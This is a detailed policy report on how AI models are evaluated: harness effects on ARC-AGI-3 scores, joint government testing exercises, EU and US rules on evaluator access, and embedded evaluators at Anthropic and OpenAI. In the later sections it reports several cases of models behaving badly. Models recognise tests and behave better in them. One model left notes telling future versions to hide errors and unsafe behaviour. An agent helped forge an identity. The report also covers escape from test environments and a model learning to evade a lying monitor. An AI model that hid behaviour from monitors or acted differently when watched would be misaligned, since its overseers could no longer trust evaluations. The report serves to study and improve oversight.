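ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. It measures unusually cleanly how much the software around a model matters, though it isn't a safety test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, which are the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves.

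The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing their content.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These scores used different settings for how much the model reasons. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the harness still accounts for almost 36 points. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness.

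OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because customers do. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also measured a large gain.

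ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the help its developer built for it. Someone assessing a dangerous capability would usually want the Provider Adapter result, since a criminal will use whatever software works best. If a rule required stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 80 per cent on a test like this, it would apply to Astra under only one of the two harnesses.

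Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published this comparison too, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two harnesses, which makes the mistake easier to avoid.

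Human performance on the test also depends on how it is defined. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set. Both can be true because the first figure measures whether people can finish the games, while the second is a score that also rewards using few moves.

### Three joint tests by government institutes

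Government institutes have studied this problem by running tests together. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has members from nine countries and the EU.

#### The first exercise

In the first exercise, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They used three public benchmarks and compared their results on two of them. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer in the text, to see whether the model invents one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

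| Institute | GSM8K, per cent correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The gap on GSM8K was unintended. The teams had all given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore recorded almost three times as many errors as the US. By sharing code and reading each other's transcripts, the teams traced much of the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to how their software picked out the final answer.

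On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see the effect. The US team spent more time refining its prompts and got a score 9.4 points higher than the UK team's. Both scores are valid, but the UK score is closer to what the model does with little help, and the US score is closer to what it can do with careful prompting.

Llama is an open model, so none of the three teams depended on its developer for access, and these gaps came only from differences in method. With a closed model, differences in access could add to them.

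The network concluded that "small methodological differences can have a large impact". Its members discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results. They also found it useful to report a range of scores from different prompting strategies, because a single score doesn't show how much effort the tester put in.

#### The second and third exercises

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers languages from Cantonese to Telugu. Both a model and human graders judged the answers. To keep the model's verdicts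 from influencing the human graders, participants separated the two in the next exercise.

The third exercise tested agents in two parts (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and the UK led tests of hacking skills. The US was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used software from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

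In the fraud and leakage tests, participants disagreed over what counted as safe. If an agent sends a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, one grader may call it a leak while another considers it routine. Some graders forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess. The French chapter gives one model's pass rate in English as 60 per cent and the Canadian chapter gives it as 57.1 per cent, perhaps because they treated such cases differently.

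The participants also used two models as judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judge models disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average. They often disagreed when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Humans marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judge models passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

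An agent could also pass a test because it was incompetent. In the leakage tests, one model appeared eight points safer in Farsi than in English, and a government that read only the pass rate might conclude that the model was safer in Farsi. But the Canadian team found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and concluded that the model was less able to carry out harmful instructions, not less willing. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

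In the hacking tests, however, most changes in settings made little difference. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models from a common baseline, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompts had no significant effect overall, and raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected the results of only one model.

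The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any of these settings did. In one comparison, the better model solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks in Intercode but 10.5 per cent of those in Cybench, which uses professional-level hacking challenges. Both benchmarks measure "cyber capability", so a percentage means almost nothing unless the report names the benchmark.

Test results also depend on what "can solve" means. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some but not all of its ten attempts. A score that requires only one success would count these tasks in full, while an average over all attempts would count them in part.

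Seah and colleagues caution that they tested few models and variations, and that more capable models may respond differently. Still, the results suggest that testers need not make every setting identical. Participants recommended tuning settings such as temperature to each model before a full evaluation, since a value that suits one model can handicap another. In later guidance, the network allowed for this by asking testers to always score answers the same way but letting the settings depend on the purpose of the test.

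### Relying on another country's test

Suppose an institute in one country tests a model for five days and reports no sign that the model sabotages its work. A regulator elsewhere wants to rely on this result instead of ordering its own test. The regulator needs to know how many runs the institute did, on which version of the model, in what software and with which safeguards active. It also needs to know what the institute counted as sabotage. Without these details, the regulator can't tell whether the finding is strong or weak, so its safest course is to repeat the test.

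When a second institute repeats a test, it also needs access, which takes up the developer's staff time and creates another set of logins that someone could steal. If the developer allows only a few days for testing before launch, both institutes may spend them on the same basic checks and leave the longer ones undone.

Some repetition is still useful. The three institutes found the fault in the GSM8K results only because they had all run the same test. A planned repeat with shared code can reveal such errors, but if the methods differ in unknown ways, the second result usually cannot be compared with the first.

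Shared terms would also let countries combine their evidence. If four institutes each did 750 independent runs on the same version of a model, under the same conditions and with the same definition of the behaviour, they would have 3,000 runs between them. In the earlier example, this would reduce the chance of missing the behaviour from 47 to 5 per cent, and no institute would need more than a week. If they tested different versions or counted different things, they couldn't simply add up the runs.

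A worrying result is easier to rely on than a reassuring one. A single genuine case of sabotage shows a model can do it, whether the evaluator did 100 runs or 10,000. A "no concern" finding depends on how thoroughly the evaluator tested and what it could see.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a reassuring finding may come with many conditions. METR did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development. METR had access to the final model, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version. Without further explanation, "railfree" could mean a model without refusal training, a system without filters, or both. OpenAI also had the right to review the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

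Few evaluations come with this much detail. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what their reports include. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, called transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now".

### What better definitions would leave unsolved

Shared terms would have prevented the confused comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and made the first GSM8K gap easier to explain. But they would not give evaluators more time, and SecureBio had only four days with Astra.

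Shared definitions also wouldn't supply harder tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's 270-hour estimate is unreliable partly because METR's tasks take humans a day at most. Even if everyone agreed to count cheating as success, there would still be no good measurement for tasks of that length.

The most serious gap is between tests and real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside a test, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that testing a system adds more sources of variation than testing a model alone, and testing several systems together adds more still. Two laboratories could both be wrong about what a model will do for customers even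 if they follow the same protocol and get identical scores.

Test results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. In the third joint exercise, an agent agreed to invent an identity and submit an application for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe that nobody is watching or controlling them.

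METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to hide it. METR believes that finding out whether a model misbehaves less or only hides it better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

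The sampling formula has the same weakness, because it assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose the model in the first example recognises 90 per cent of test runs and behaves well in all of them. The dangerous behaviour still occurs in 1 run in 1,000 among customers, but in only 1 in 10,000 during testing. An evaluator with the full twenty days and 3,000 runs would have about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing the dangerous behaviour.

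## What do laws and codes require when they mention access?

The EU has detailed rules on evaluator access. The European Commission can order a developer to open a model for testing, and developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to give access to independent evaluators they choose. Neither arrangement specifies the level of access in advance. In the US, state laws and a voluntary accord deal mostly with audits and disclosure, not with what an evaluator may see or change.

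### The Commission's power to test models

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The current text of Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*) lets it evaluate a model for two reasons. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents it requested under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

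The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards. If the Commission then requests access, Article 92 allows it to ask for access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it.

Those words leave the depth of access unclear, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, settles much of it. When the Commission orders access, its decision must specify the technical means, the components of the model and the conditions. The access may include:

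- programming interfaces and internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model.

The Commission may also ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can use. This can go beyond AL3 on the scale by Charnock and colleagues, since AL3 includes neither the weights nor the hosting infrastructure.

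The regulation also has rules to stop a developer from granting access on paper but withholding it in practice. For example, if the Commission needs 3,000 runs and the developer's interface allows 100 a day, the test will take 30 days, however deep the access. The Commission can prevent this by setting a minimum speed and throughput in its decision, and the developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

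The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's work, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. This would keep the test questions from the developer, which addresses half of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues described. The regulation does not explain how the Commission would verify that the logging was off.

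The requirements are less clear about duration than about depth. The time limit in the regulation is a deadline for providing access, and neither text sets a minimum or maximum period for testing. The Commission could presumably include a testing period in its conditions.

#### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

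Such contracts do not automatically disqualify anyone. But most organisations with experience testing closed frontier models gained it by working with the developers, so a strict approach would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. A developer may object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission can end an appointment based on an objection alone only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

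#### What follows a refusal

A developer that refuses access risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The Act applies whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

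Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent infringement, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, which might matter more than a fine to a company about to launch a product.

The Commission decides what access is enough, but its request must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. A developer can ask for more time or challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the European Union. For example, the developer could argue that testing a model's refusals does not require access to its weights.

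#### Limits on the power

Staffing and test facilities affect how much the Commission can do with this power. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise.

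The other is whether the power applies to unreleased models. Stan describes it as covering models before release, but Article 92 does not mention release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an OpenAI test. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

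That argument would cover an escape, but not necessarily a model that stays on the developer's servers and causes no trouble. If the narrower reading is right, the Commission might have to wait for a launch before it could demand to test the model, even though finding a dangerous capability is most useful before launch.

### What developers promise under the Code

In the voluntary Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers evaluator access before and after a model's release.

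Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to the signatories' own tests. Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it judges the model "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other sign of materially greater risk.

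The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A developer that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not address cases where evaluators turn down the work because the terms are poor. If every evaluator declined an offer of three days of queries, the developer might claim the exception, although the AI Office could reply that the offer was never serious.

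Evaluators whom the developer does appoint must receive "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Appendix 3.4 explains what this involves:

- Access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.
- Information covers the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
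- Time must be enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Other resources include computing power, staff and engineering help, for example to find software bugs that make the model look less capable than it is.

These requirements can conflict with the Code's own security measures. Appendix 3.2 suggests adapting rate limits, among other things, to find the full extent of a model's capabilities, while Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of outputs to protect unreleased weights. Appendix 3.4 says developers should consider the security risks of deeper access, so a developer can cite one part of the Code when restricting access that another part seems to offer.

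Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

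Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators and their work. Developers may not train models on evaluators' test questions without permission, or retaliate against those who test responsibly and follow the disclosure procedure. Developers normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Levels AL1 to AL3 include no such protections.

The three EU provisions give quite different answers to the same questions.

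| | Article 92 | Code, before release | Code, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The Commission or experts it appoints | Independent evaluators the developer appoints | Independent evaluators the developer selects under published criteria |
| To what | Whatever the decision specifies, up to weights and hosting infrastructure | "Adequate" access, including internals "as appropriate" | Most capable released version, its chains of thought, version with fewest safeguards |
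| For how long | No fixed period | At least 20 business days in most cases | No fixed period |
| Who decides what is enough | The Commission, subject to the courts | The developer at first, then the AI Office if it investigates | The developer at first, then the AI Office if it investigates |
| What follows a refusal | Fines, possible limits on sale | No remedy for the evaluator; the AI Office may investigate | No remedy for the evaluator; the AI Office may investigate |

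### Do AL1, AL2 and AL3 match the Code?

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A developer may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Best practice means the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice.

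In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these three standards. They equate AL1 with best practice and treat it as the minimum under the Code. AL2 corresponds to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods.

Charnock and colleagues base their case for AL1 partly on Measure 3.5, which requires developers to give outside evaluators the least restricted version of the model and its chains of thought after release. They infer that developers must give the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are probably similar. Appendix 3.4 supports this inference by listing both items for evaluations before release. The inference is weaker for checkpoints, which AL1 also includes, because Measure 3.5 mentions versions with fewer safeguards but not versions saved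 earlier in training.

For AL2, they point out that developers have previously offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave government institutes in the UK and US several versions of their safeguards to test, with details of how the safeguards worked. For AL3, they note that outside evaluators have not tried white-box methods on closed models, so such access must go beyond the state of the art.

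#### Where the match is weak

The Code calls for "adequate" access, but its glossary defines only "appropriate". Appendix 3.4 refers to the three standards through phrases such as "as appropriate", so matching them to levels of access is a reasonable interpretation, but the Code never makes that link.

Activations and gradients are harder to classify, because Charnock and colleagues put them in AL3, the most experimental level, while Appendix 3.4 names them first in its list of what adequate access includes. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a list that is "the minimum required by the term referred to", so on a strict reading an evaluator should receive both as part of the minimum. The words "as appropriate" allow a milder reading, in which evaluators receive them only when the test requires it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*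 (2025) gives them as examples of adequate access. None of these readings places them beyond the state of the art in every case.

AL1 also seems too low for many evaluations. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations, including outside ones, to use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and mentions fine-tuning as one of them. Evaluators at AL1 cannot fine-tune the model, so they would have to reach the required standard by other means. Under the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures will "often" have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, it would often be the minimum. Charnock and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that best practice may not be enough to comply.

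The time requirement has the opposite problem, because developers often give evaluators far less time than it sets. AL1 requires at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. The 20-day figure comes from the Code's text, and it is hard to describe as best practice if best practice means what developers accept.

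The evidence for AL2 is also dated. Several of its examples are features that developers offered to ordinary customers in 2022 and 2023. AL2 is therefore probably not the state of the art for safety evaluation in 2026, though it may still be more access than evaluators usually receive.

Charnock and colleagues concede that they relied on public information, which may not reflect the access companies actually give, and that the Code is open to interpretation. Their match is useful as a proposal, and it is strongest on helpful-only models and chains of thought, which the Code names directly. But a developer that provided AL1 could not assume it had complied, because the Code ties access to the particular risk and test. A package that is adequate for a minor update might be inadequate for a model with new cyber abilities.

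### Audits and disclosure in the US

California's SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it. A developer could comply by reporting that none did. The state can fine a developer for failing to publish the report or for breaking its own framework, so it can fine a developer for turning an evaluator away only if the framework promised access.

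New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and gives evaluators no general right to test a model. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits from 2028.

An annual audit doesn't guarantee an evaluation before each release, since a developer that launches a model every three months could release four between audits. The access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. An auditor mostly needs records and staff interviews to check whether a developer followed its own procedures, but may have to test the model to check whether the developer's claims about it are true. A law that requires an audit without specifying the question doesn't establish how deep the auditor's access must be.

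Two California bills address who may certify AI developers or audit AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then gain a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and would have created a way for people to report misconduct. Registration might make auditors more trustworthy, but it does not require developers to give them access.

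President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that refused its auditor access to a model would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under it.

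The UK relies on voluntary agreements too. AISI has tested many models before release, but no law obliges a developer to admit it.

### Open wording or fixed rules

The EU had good reasons to use words like "appropriate" in its rules. Different tests need different access, so a single list of required access would either give some evaluators the wrong access or give all of them full access, which would increase the security risk for no benefit.

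Open wording also goes out of date more slowly. A rule written in 2023 might have required log-probabilities, which help less with models that reason at length or use tools. A developer could have met that rule while withholding the chain of thought, which evaluators now find more useful. The Code's opening principles give the rapid pace of AI development as a reason to interpret its commitments by their purpose.

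This flexibility makes the Code harder to enforce. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator 15 business days. Under a fixed minimum of 20, the AI Office would only have to count the days to prove a breach. Under the Code, 20 days is appropriate for "most" risks and methods, so the developer can argue that this case was an exception, perhaps because the evaluator used an existing test that needed no new design. The AI Office would then have to show that the test required more time, probably with evidence from the evaluator, who may hope to work with the developer again.

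The uncertainty affects careful developers as well. A developer that gives evaluators 15 days in good faith may learn only during an investigation that the AI Office considers this inadequate. It might respond by providing more access than necessary or by copying its competitors. Copying would be especially convenient because the Code defines best practice by what developers accept. If they all gave evaluators a week, they could claim that a week was best practice, though the Code's 20-day figure would weaken that claim.

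But a developer can easily satisfy a fixed rule without giving an evaluator much access. For example, a rule that counted only days would treat 20 business days with a limit of 50 runs a day the same as 20 business days with a limit of 150. At the lower limit, the evaluator gets 1,000 runs and has about a 37 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, compared with about 5 per cent for 3,000 runs.

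Measure 10.1 of the Code partly addresses the problem by requiring developers to record their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or more advanced method, and to show these records to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could then compare explanations across companies. A developer's claim that activations were too risky to share would be harder to defend if a similar company had shared them safely.

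Article 92 offers a stronger solution because it doesn't list the access that every evaluation needs, but requires the Commission to specify the access in each decision. The developer then knows what it must provide, and a breach is easy to identify. For example, a developer that provides only an API has clearly breached a decision requiring read access to the weights by 1 March. This approach is harder to apply to the Code, under which developers arrange evaluations themselves and the AI Office may not see the terms until afterwards. Open wording is therefore a bigger problem in the Code, because developers interpret their own commitments.

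### What the Commission has enforced so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data.

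TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests. She also said the Commission had sent guidelines on how companies should conduct outside evaluations, because the models had become so hard to assess.

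These requests come at an early stage of enforcement. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can proceed to its own evaluation under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. No Article 92 access order appears to have become public. When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

Enforcement therefore supports neither side yet. Nobody has shown that the AI Office can prove a breach of a requirement that relies on a word like "adequate", and no developer is publicly known to have escaped a penalty because the word was too vague. The guidelines are the closest thing to evidence, and they support the critics, because the Commission would have had less reason to send them if the Code had been clear enough on its own. But defenders of open wording would reply that such rules should combine a stable text with guidance that the regulator can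 update.

The European Commission's AI Office is still working out what some of the terms mean in practice. It has published a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In its *Call for participants*, it asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

SecureBio had four business days with Astra, compared with the Code's 20, which would make this a natural test case. OpenAI has signed the Code, and it released Astra a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI might answer that SecureBio was only one of several evaluators, that it used familiar methods, or that other evaluators had more time. The AI Office could ask for the records behind any of these answers. If they were insufficient, it could test the model itself under Article 92, but testing would not establish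 how long SecureBio should have had.

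## What does "employee-level access" mean in practice?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Neither said which employees it meant. By mid-November they had announced very different arrangements, and several critics concluded that OpenAI had not kept its promise.

### Two promises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes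 work inside banks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too. Boise State Public Radio gives his phrase as "employee level", and people now use the two versions interchangeably.

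Neither version specifies which employee's access it means. A salesperson, an engineer who runs training and a member of the security team all have employee-level access, but each can open different files.

The comparison also leaves out publication. An ordinary employee has to keep the company's secrets or risk dismissal, so an evaluator with exactly an employee's rights could learn a great deal but not publish it. Evaluators wanted to see what an employee sees and still be free to report it, as an outsider would be.

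### Why evaluators wanted more than the finished model

Most outside evaluators test the final checkpoint shortly before launch. Apollo Research argues that such tests will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. It proposes "training-run assessments", which examine how the model developed. Evaluators would study intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received, the examples it learned from, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

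Suppose a monitor flags a model for lying in 3 per cent of its training tasks. The developer penalises the flagged lies, and the flags stop. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to tell lies that the monitor misses. An evaluator who tests only the final model with a similar monitor will see no lies in either case. With the training records, the evaluator could examine the early lies and search the final model for subtler versions.

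In a similar case during training, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo plans to carry out training-run assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard, but the case for them doesn't depend on who carries them out.

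Some behaviour may also appear only when a developer's own staff use a model, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test inside OpenAI, and an evaluator who arrived just before a product launch could easily have missed it.

METR had already tried a review designed to assess whole companies at regular intervals, whatever their release schedules. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. Each company then approved what METR could disclose about it.

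Even so, METR had to rely on what the companies provided. The AL1 to AL3 scales have the same limitation, because they list items that an evaluator can ask for by name. Employees also learn things they never thought to ask about, such as by reading an argument between two colleagues or hearing that someone switched off a monitor last week. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that they could make similar discoveries.

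### The conditions each side set

On 18 September, six days after the promises, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and all signed in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
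- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact their reports only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
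- Evaluators get access "equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees", apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The last condition identifies the employee as a senior staff member who carries out comparable risk assessments. The signatories say evaluators should have the systems, data, tools and rooms available to such staff, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. They would let a company remove intellectual property from a public report, but not hide it from the evaluators on that ground.

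Many signatories work for organisations that would benefit from these terms. For example, Jacob Steinhardt is the chief executive of the research lab Transluce, and Charles Foster works at METR. Both organisations later accepted narrower terms from OpenAI.

OpenAI published its own expectations on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they consisted of four areas to assess and seven principles, including time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. This reasoning applies well to a faulty filter but less well to a finding that managers ignored a warning, which no software update can fix. In that case, the delay mostly gives the company time to prepare its reply.

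Apollo Research built its 30 September principles around checking developers' safety claims. If a developer claims that its monitors would catch sabotage, for instance, the evaluator asks for the evidence and tries to prove the claim wrong. The evaluator therefore needs access to whatever bears on the claim. But the assessment might not cover a danger that the developer has made no claim about.

METR added its own proposals on 14 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's version of the comparison, access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That might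 be less than a senior risk assessor has, so the people asking for employee-like access had different employees in mind.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI described its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot that OpenAI ran over the summer with METR and Redwood Research.

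| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR: six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Company computers, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | More limited access, for a narrow task |
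| OpenAI, METR and Redwood: one person each, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some technical staff; an escort on site and devices that stayed there |
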